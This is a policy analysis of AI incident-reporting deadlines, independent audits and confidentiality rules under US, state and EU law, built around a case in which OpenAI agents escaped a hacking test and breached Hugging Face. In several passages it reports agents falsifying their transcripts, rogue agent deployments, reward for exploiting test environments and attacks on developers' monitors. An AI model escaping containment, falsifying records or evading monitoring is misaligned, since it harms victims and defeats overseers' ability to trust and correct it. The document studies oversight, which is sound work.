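| 132 | The developer reports to the Under Secretary | FRONTIER Act, 72 hours |
| 190 | The developer reports to the European AI Office | Code of Practice, 5 days |
| 446 | The Dutch company sends its final report on the flaw | Cyber Resilience Act, 14 days after the patch |

European authorities learn about the intrusion on the second day and the flaw on the third, but they may not learn that an AI model was responsible until hour 190, almost eight days after the break-in. The developer stopped the model at hour 60, so investigators could spend the next 130 hours looking for a human intruder who does not exist. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the power supply, the report would have been due by hour 118 under the Code's two-day deadline.

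California, New York and Illinois would receive no mandatory report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The supplier could still report the incident to California through the channel SB 53 provides for members of the public, but the state has no duty to read those reports.

The developer could easily have learned of the attack before either European company, for example by noticing the escape within an hour. The Code would still have allowed it five days to tell the AI Office. That is several times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over a hardened test network, so a capable model could do a great deal of damage in that time if another copy were still running.

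### How the older duties have worked

CIRCIA shows how long a reporting duty can take to come into force. Congress passed it in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks exposed the limits of voluntary reporting. CISA then missed the statutory deadline for its final rule, and a shutdown of its parent department further disrupted the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA did not issue the rule in September either, and sent the text to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The text was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

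In the meantime, CISA has added detail on attackers' techniques to its existing incident form. The White House review has also given companies another chance to lobby, as the law firm Wiley points out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The FRONTIER Act would be less exposed to such delays because it defines its incidents and deadlines in the statute, but developers would still have to file through a channel that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to build.

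NIS2, by contrast, was late because it is a directive, which each member state had to put into national law by October 2024. The next month, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for not fully doing so. The AI Act avoids this delay because it applies directly, and reports on general-purpose models go mainly to one office.

The law firm DLA Piper's January 2025 survey found an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe under the GDPR's 72-hour reporting duty. That suggests companies can routinely meet a short deadline. It is not evidence that the reports prevented much harm, and no regulator could investigate that many in depth.

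Under the SEC's rule, some companies used the Form 8-K item for material incidents to disclose events they had not yet assessed or had found immaterial. In May 2024, the SEC official in charge of corporate filings asked them to disclose such events under a different item of the form, so that investors could tell which incidents were material. The ransomware group ALPHV also tried to exploit the rule before it was in force. In November 2023, it complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack in time. Confidential reports to an AI authority give criminals less to exploit than public disclosures do.

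### Duplicate reports and the single reporting point

American companies have complained about overlapping duties for years. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a Government Accountability Office panel heard again in 2026 that one incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies with different definitions and deadlines. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting CIRCIA into existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Until the White House releases the rule, nobody outside government can check how well it fits with existing ones.

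SB 53 has a sensible way to reduce duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal standard complies with California's reporting rules, but it breaks California law if it does not meet that standard. The federal standard need not require a report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly.

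In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single reporting point as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it. An organisation would file once, and the system would pass the information to the right authorities under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws, including the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms. The proposal would also extend the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours. Companies would not have to use the new system until 18 months after the law enters into force, so it could not be fully in operation before mid-2027. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own platform for manufacturers, also run by ENISA.

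The proposal did not cover serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act. In the example above, the supplier could have combined its NIS2 and data protection reports, but the developer would still have reported separately to the AI Office. Someone would then have had to notice that ENISA's information about the flaw and the AI Office's information about the model concerned the same attack. Adding the AI Office to the system and giving each incident a common reference number would help more than merging the forms.

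A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that, for high-risk AI systems, the AI Act already limits double reporting by companies with equivalent duties under other EU laws, including financial firms under DORA. Article 55 has no such exception for developers of general-purpose models. That is probably right, because the victim's report lacks the developer's knowledge of its model. It is wasteful for one company to send the same facts to five agencies, but reports from the victim, the manufacturer and the developer overlap much less.

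### Speed and accuracy

Early reports are often wrong, as was OpenAI's first account of why its models acted as they did. A company under pressure to report within a day may name the wrong model, miss some of the victims or raise a false alarm. Its engineers also have to answer officials' questions while trying to contain the attack.

These are good reasons to keep the first report short, but not to delay it for long. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act require very little in the first 24 hours and leave analysis for later. AI developers could report in the same way. A developer rarely needs two weeks to state that one of its agents entered an outside network, which network it entered and whether the agent has stopped. An error about motive in such a notice would do little damage, provided the law required a correction.

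The reporting deadline would have to run from an event staff can observe. DORA offers a useful model. A financial firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, so slow classification cannot postpone the report indefinitely. Classification uses measurable criteria, and Gomez and colleagues list several, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and costs above €100,000. For a frontier developer, the outer limit could run from the moment staff see an agent in a system it has no permission to enter, even if they have not yet decided how to classify the event legally.

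Companies will worry that a hasty notice could count against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice. Developers are more likely to trust that assurance if the first form covers only observable facts and questions of fault come later.

Prompt notice also helps preserve evidence. Freshfields notes that providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of an incident. The Code has no such rule for general-purpose models. Signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years, but a developer could retrain or delete the model itself before the five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack.

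## Independent audit of developers' risk assessments

Every reporting deadline depends on the developer noticing an event and judging that it may qualify. Without an outside check, the company alone decides what to monitor, which alerts to follow up and which events the law covers, and it can make honest mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed it had gone 11 months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, but a similar one could affect the monitoring meant to catch a cyberattack.

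An outsider can check three things:

- whether the developer followed its own framework (a compliance audit)
- whether the framework and safeguards are good enough (an adequacy assessment)
- whether the model's capabilities are what the developer says they are (a capability evaluation).

A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not whether its developer can keep it inside a test environment. METR released a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to its publications list. About two weeks later, agents running on that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

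### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, every large frontier developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. The auditor would get timely access to all reasonably necessary records, staff and systems, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer could make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible for details of an unpatched flaw, but they would seriously hinder the review of activity logs, because an auditor who cannot copy the logs will struggle to analyse them with its own software or compare them with later versions.

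The auditor's report would have to state whether the developer had "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff had been given the power to carry out the framework. It would also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to federal officials and the state attorneys general who had opted in.

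The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary only the redacted report, even on request, but the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The first audits may also reveal little, because the deadline for hiring an auditor is the same as the deadline for publishing a framework, so an auditor could start work only a day after the framework is published.

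### The adequacy assessment for the largest developers

The bill would also require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. Applicants would submit a plan describing their benchmarks and methods, their staff's technical qualifications and how they would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

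The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits and estimates a 5% chance that it leads to a cyberattack causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model would pass, although few people would call a 5% chance of such an attack acceptable. The verifier would also have to estimate economic benefits, which is not a security expert's job, and the developer would probably supply most of the figures.

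The bill's audit procedure is stronger than its audit standard. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not negotiate over the findings before officials saw them. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to adopt the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's regulations could.

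Verifiers would also have duties between reports. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. OpenAI's conclusion in September that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold could well have led to one. If a verifier found that a model fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

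These assessments would cover internal use, so they would have covered the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack. But the duty would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client, so it would never begin if no qualified organisation applied.

### What the states and the EU require

The Illinois audit duty, which starts in 2028, attracted little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes independence rules much like the federal bill's. Under these rules, the auditor and developer may have no financial ties beyond the fee, and the fee may not depend on the result.

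Law firms disagree about what the Illinois auditor has to examine. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe an audit of compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, while Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins describe one that covers the Act's requirements in general. The auditor would check whether the developer had filed every incident report it owed under the broader reading, but only whether it had followed the incident procedures in its framework under the narrower one.

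California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but do not require them to use any. A company that used none could comply by saying so. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required companies to take part in third-party audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without robust outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the point is hard to dispute, because an official who sees only what a company publishes will usually learn of a broken promise through a whistleblower or after a disaster.

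In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reach a milder version of the same conclusion. They explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. They think California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect early choices about the level of detail in frameworks and the triage of incident reports to shape the regime for years. Both choices affect what an auditor could do, since nobody can audit a vague framework or a report that omits the main facts.

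The EU Code concentrates on testing the model. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer does not need outside evaluators if it judges the model to be similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. It also does not need them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

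| Law or bill | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? | What can the model do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside check | Developer describes any outside assessment | Developer describes any outside assessment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Developer describes any outside assessment | Developer describes any outside assessment |
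| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Annual audit | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Annual audit | Licensed verifier, at least every six months | Covered by the verifier where its methods require |
| EU Code of Practice | No annual outside audit | Partly, through outside evaluation | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |

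The July version of the federal bill would have barred states from requiring their own third-party audits, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and so would have replaced the Illinois duty. The November revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

### How a weak framework passes

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it operates as intended. This is accurate but incomplete, because the company itself decides how its risk management is intended to operate.

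Suppose one developer promises to investigate within 24 hours every alert about an agent reaching the internet, and meets that deadline for 90% of alerts. Another promises to review alerts "as appropriate" and does so once a month. An auditor would report a deviation at the first company and probably none at the second, even though the second company is much more dangerous. Audits will therefore give a developer's lawyers good reason to remove numbers and deadlines from its framework.

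A narrow framework causes the same problem. The framework OpenAI designated under SB 53 covers internal models only in some cases, so an auditor could have examined the company's compliance with it in June 2026 without looking at the ExploitGym tests. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would help if officials wrote them in terms an auditor could check. The adequacy assessment addresses the problem directly, but only for companies in the highest tier.

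### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer would choose and pay its own auditor and verifier. The FRONTIER Act would ban financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor, and payments tied to the audit's result. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers.

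These rules do more to prevent shareholdings than to remove the pressure on verifiers to keep a client. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so a verifier might have only a few clients. If it had three that paid equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a third. The bill would let a developer switch verifiers after a critical report without explaining why.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer that pays it no fee. METR's policy is not to take payment for its assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with companies affected its judgment. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor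 especially relevant. One reader replied that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. A legal duty would only partly change this, because the company would need an evaluation but could still choose a more agreeable evaluator.

It would be better if the Under Secretary assigned verifiers and collected the fees. The bill already contains a limited version of this, since it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. Using that power often would make it risky for a verifier to be lenient with a client.

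### What the threat of losing a licence does

The regulations would have to provide for revoking a verifier's licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the model failed because the developer did not make the correction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier earns $10 million a year from each of three clients and discovers a weakness at one of them. If it keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that the weakness leads to a proven failure and the verifier loses its licence and five years' income, or $150 million. The expected cost of silence is $3 million. If it reports the weakness, there is a 10% chance that the client leaves, which would cost $50 million over five years. The expected cost of reporting is $5 million, so silence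 is the better choice financially. If the chance of a proven failure were 5%, the expected cost of silence would be $7.5 million, and reporting would be the better choice financially.

The threat of losing its licence therefore deters a verifier only if officials tend to find out about failures, and they would learn of many from incident reports. After a serious lapse, the verifier and the developer would both be better off if nobody reported it. A verifier that exposed an unreported incident might lose its licence as a result, so an authority has reason not to rely on verifiers to do this.

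A verifier that took the threat seriously could also protect itself by recommending a long list of expensive corrections at every assessment. The developer would ignore some of them, and officials would have trouble telling which mattered. Requiring that the verifier had identified the relevant fault limits this tactic but doesn't prevent it.

The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only three organisations had licences, the clients of one that lost its licence might find that the other two had no capacity to take them on. Whether the organisation had failed would also be open to argument, because a model whose benefits outweighed its risks could have met the bill's standard and still caused a disaster.

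The threat of lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be careful. The bill would give licensed verifiers immunity from claims arising from a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A company that lost all its data in a catastrophic cyberattack could not sue the verifier that had passed the model. Few organisations would take on the work without some protection, since one claim could run to billions of dollars. But with this immunity, a careless verifier would risk losing little besides its licence.

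### Outside reviews in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders review their risk assessments, and METR has published many of the results. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. METR saw the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) took the same approach to a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged, among other things, whether Anthropic's redactions balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency.

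In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR agreed largely because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any field of research.

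METR (2026) criticized how Anthropic surveyed its employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title and labels also hinted at the expected result. Five employees at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

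A compliance audit might have missed all of this, because Anthropic had done an assessment and published the result. The public could not have discovered the missing answer from the published summary. METR learned of it through correspondence with Anthropic, which is a good argument for giving reviewers access to the underlying evidence and time to ask questions.

Anthropic could veto publication of this review. It did not do so or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. The four participants in the Frontier Risk Report (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already had no right to approve the publication as a whole. They could redact their own non-public information and, until they approved its use, could withdraw without the public being told. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

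The Frontier Risk Report looked at participating companies' internal agents between mid-February and mid-March 2026, and METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The report concluded that such agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR published it in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The warning was good, but OpenAI had no obligation to act on it.

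The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI at first planned to have METR on its premises for only two days. After METR raised questions about its datasets and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

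Reviews also tend to arrive late. METR began its formal work on the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. When Anthropic published its next report in August, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). METR's reviews of two sections came out about ten and twelve weeks later.

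### Too few auditors, with too many secrets

METR took nine weeks to review one section of one Anthropic report. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to assess risks from biological weapons to cyberattacks at least twice a year. METR has done more of this work in public than almost anyone, yet it said in its review that it lacked the expertise in fields such as cybersecurity to deeply investigate one of Anthropic's assumptions. The bill would let verifiers subcontract specialised work, but specialists are also scarce.

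Developers, regulators and evaluators recruit from the same small group of people. By the time the Carnegie guide appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives SB 53 incident reports, and an adviser to the project had gone to OpenAI. According to the guide, they finished their work on it before moving. Such moves spread useful knowledge, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a ban on financial interests does not cover that incentive.

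Software can make up for some of the shortage, but it can be expensive. METR used AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts and received about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for the investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that METR had relied on the same model responsible for some of the misconduct. This is a risk if models conceal one another's misconduct. Auditors could reduce it by using a different developer's model and checking a sample by hand.

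Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to publicly available models from one of its researchers' machines and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before METR identified the source. In May, other attackers systematically probed its systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models. At about the same time, a bug in one of METR's public tools made unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model output, accessible in principle. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never accessed the data.

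METR was admirably frank in its disclosure and has since separated its public systems from its internal ones. But a verifier working for several frontier developers would hold details of their unreleased models and weak safeguards, which could make it a better target for attackers than any single developer. Developers will cite this risk when they restrict verifiers' access, sometimes with justification. The FRONTIER Act deals with this reasonably well for verifiers by requiring that developers' restrictions be narrowly tailored and that verifiers' reports describe any material limit on access, but neither requirement applies to the compliance audit.

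### Checking the decisions not to report

None of these laws or bills explicitly requires an auditor to examine events that a developer decided not to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor would review the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, and a verifier would assess "risk-monitoring". A thorough auditor or verifier might ask for records of unreported events, but the bill does not require developers to keep any.

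The bill also limits what a verifier could do if it found an unreported incident. The verifier can refer violations of the section on verification to the attorney general, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. It could still describe the incident in its next report to the Under Secretary, which might be months away. A compliance auditor would have no direct route to officials, because the developer receives the audit report and passes it on.

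A proper audit would start with the developer's log of each unusual event, what the developer decided about it and why. The auditor would then sample events the developer had closed and compare the facts of each with the reporting trigger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published by GovAI, lists evidence that would help explain an agent's behaviour: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

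An auditor's chance of finding unreported incidents depends heavily on how it samples the developer's alerts. Suppose a developer closes 20,000 alerts in a year without reporting them, and 10 of those were reportable. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of the 10. If the auditor first separated out the 400 alerts in which an agent had contacted an outside system, and these included 8 of the 10, a random sample of just 100 from that group would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. The auditor rather than the developer should therefore choose the categories, and would need the whole log to do so.

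OpenAI's on-call staff made a decision of this kind on 27 June, when they let an evaluation continue after an alert. An auditor working from the log could have asked who made the decision, what they knew about the agents seen on the internet in May, and whether anyone had considered a report.

A log contains only what the developer detected, however, and OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on the ExploitGym tests. An auditor would also need a list of every place where the company runs its models, to compare with the places it monitors. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI in October. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. An auditor could use similar planted tests to estimate how many real incidents a company would miss. If the auditor staged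 50 harmless escapes and staff noticed 35, the company's incident reports would probably omit many real ones.

Agent transcripts may be unreliable, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. Auditors should compare transcripts with records that agents cannot alter, such as network traffic stored on a separate system. METR argued in October that developers should protect their observation tools as security-critical infrastructure, which would help auditors as well as developers.

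METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst incidents, or at least review it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data seems warranted because, Axios reports, OpenAI's own investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment, which an auditor could not have learned from policies and incident forms alone.

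Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so it would be impractical for every rejected alert. Sampling takes much less work, and auditors could do it every quarter rather than once a year. An annual audit that began in January 2027 would have examined the decision of 27 June about six months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

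## Who sees the reports: confidentiality, warning others and publication

An incident report normally goes to one or two public offices, and the laws restrict who else can read it. These restrictions protect trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws, but because of them another company with the same flaw may never learn about it.

### California's portal and annual summary

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services takes reports through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers and the public can both file there confidentially. The office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review one from the public.

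SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a rival company cannot demand a copy. The office or the state's attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity.

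That list of recipients leaves out the companies a model has attacked, other developers, other states and foreign governments. The office could presumably write its own warning without the sensitive parts of a report, but no clause requires it to. The same Cal OES unit already offers California's public bodies free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates cyber threat warnings among state and local governments. The office could warn those bodies through the center, but it would need another channel to reach private companies.

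The public will see only an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. Its entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists nothing filed so far. The first edition may be very short, since none of the best-known incidents of 2026 is known to have led to a report in California.

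### The EU, New York and Illinois

In the EU, a developer reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the officials who handle such information to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and ongoing investigations. They must also delete data once they no longer need it. Deletion is good security practice, but officials who apply the rule too strictly could lose old reports they need to spot a recurring failure.

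Article 78 of the EU AI Act does not stop authorities from issuing warnings, so the AI Office has clearer permission to alert others than its Californian counterpart. But the Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish a regular summary of incidents involving general-purpose models. Anyone can request a document under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can usually refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

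In practice, the public has learned about the AI Office's work from press reports. For example, Euractiv reported on the RubyGems case, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) covers the Office's scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic.

New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's will go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer in Illinois is likely to be more guarded in what it tells the agency trying to contain an incident, because the attorney general, who may sue over it, will also receive the report. Annual state reports begin in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

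Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for limiting what officials may share from developers' assessments of internal use. These assessments may contain the earliest signs of a national security problem, which the federal government is better equipped to handle than the states. The two argue that the assessments would be much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act's confidentiality rules

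Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, only staff with a specific need to know could read a report sent to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general who opted in would get copies of incident reports and of the regular summaries of risks from internal use, but the need-to-know rule would bind only the Under Secretary. Each state office that received copies would be another place an intruder could try to steal them. The bill provides for secure transmission to the states but does not specify how their offices must store the reports, and it does not exempt the copies from state public-records laws.

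The federal bill has a similar gap. It exempts licensed verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports. If someone requested an incident report, officials would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, and might have to review the report passage by passage. The requester could argue that Congress had deliberately protected one kind of report and left the other open. The developer would reply that the bill calls the reporting channel confidential. The gap looks like a drafting oversight, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

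Congress and the President would receive an anonymised annual summary, starting no later than January 2028. If the Secretary of Commerce issued a final emergency order against a model, the Secretary would have to publish it with any necessary redactions, and the order would identify the developer. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days.

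### What each audience needs

| Audience | What it needs to learn | How soon | Does an AI law guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority | Which systems the model reached and whether it has stopped | Within a day | Partly: only for reportable events, and often later than a day |
| Victims | When the model got in, what it touched and which passwords to change | Immediately | No |
| Software makers and other developers | The weakness they share and how to fix or work around it | The maker immediately, others once they can act on it | No |
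| The public | What happened, who was responsible and what has changed | Within weeks | Partly: anonymised annual summaries in the US, no regular summary in the EU |

Surprisingly, SB 53, the EU Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act do not expressly require a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model broke into its systems. OpenAI voluntarily told Hugging Face within about a day of connecting its model to the break-in. By contrast, the Philadelphia police criticised how long it took for them to hear about the false tip from an Anthropic model, according to Hoefer.

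A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends entirely on this notice. It may have duties of its own, such as telling customers that someone has taken their personal data, which it can't perform until it knows about the intrusion. Requiring developers to notify any outside organisation whose systems their model has entered without permission would add little work, because they have to identify those systems anyway.

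Some victims can see an intruding agent but don't know whose it is. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents in its network, it could have asked OpenAI to stop them before OpenAI's own investigation made the link. A misbehaving agent could easily remove an identifying mark that it carried. A register of the network addresses each developer uses for internal tests would be harder to evade, although an agent could still do so by routing its traffic through someone else's machine.

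Other developers need to know about a weakness before they run a similar test. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require companies to routinely share lessons across the industry. Companies could send such lessons to US agencies through the voluntary federal channels created in October, but other developers would still depend on those agencies to pass them on.

### Reporting a flaw before it is fixed

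According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents in the Hugging Face case escaped by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability. A full public account on the first day could have shown attackers how to use the flaw, but telling no one would have left other organisations running the same software exposed, perhaps including other laboratories that relied on it to contain their own models.

Security researchers usually handle this problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

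1. The finder tells the software's maker privately.
2. The two agree on a publication date, often up to 90 days away, and the maker writes a patch.
3. If several makers share the flaw, a neutral coordinator, such as a national cyber agency, contacts all of them.
4. They publish the flaw under a standard identifier, normally along with the patch, so that defenders can check whether they are affected.

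If criminals are already using the flaw, the finder often publishes sooner, because secrecy then mainly keeps defenders from protecting themselves. Releasing a patch can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, and AI models make this faster. Organisations therefore need the warning at the same time as the patch.

The EU already has much of what it needs to link AI incident reports to coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The NIS2 Directive requires every member state to designate a response team to coordinate such disclosure. An AI developer could send the technical details of a flaw to this coordinator and the software's maker as soon as it identified the flaw. In its report to the AI Office, the developer would then need to state only that it had sent them, and when. The AI Office could understand the incident without accumulating working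 exploits, and the publication of the patch would be a natural time to release a fuller account.

The 90-day convention would need adjusting. If one developer's model can find a flaw during a test, a rival's model of similar ability may soon find it too, as may a criminal using a good open-weight model. That favours a shorter default. But a few volunteers maintaining free software may be unable to fix a dozen flaws in a month, so the coordinator would need the power to grant extensions.

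Weaknesses in AI models fit the process less well. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, there may be no quick patch, and nobody can recall model weights once they are published. The details should stay private while developers add filters. Findings about how models behave are much safer to publish. OpenAI disclosed that the agents mostly discussed tasks that none of its models had solved before the incident. This is a useful warning for people who design tests, and it gives hackers almost no help.

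### Anonymous summaries of a very small industry

Both California's law and the FRONTIER Act rely on anonymised summaries, which are hard to keep anonymous when there are so few frontier developers.

Suppose the federal list of registered large developers has six names on it. The annual summary reports that, in the third quarter, a large developer's model left an internal hacking test and entered another company's systems. A reader could narrow down the list like this:

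| Clue | Developers left |
|---|---|
| The public list of large developers | 6 |
| Four of them are known to test unreleased models for hacking ability | 4 |
| Two of those four delayed a release that autumn | 2 |
| One of those two changed its framework in October and gave better test isolation as the reason | 1 |

The reader cannot be certain, since another company might have run a similar test without announcing it, but most people would consider this evidence enough. The bill would require two of the clues to be published, the list and large developers' justifications for any material change to their frameworks. A rival can also rule itself out, because it knows whether the incident was its own.

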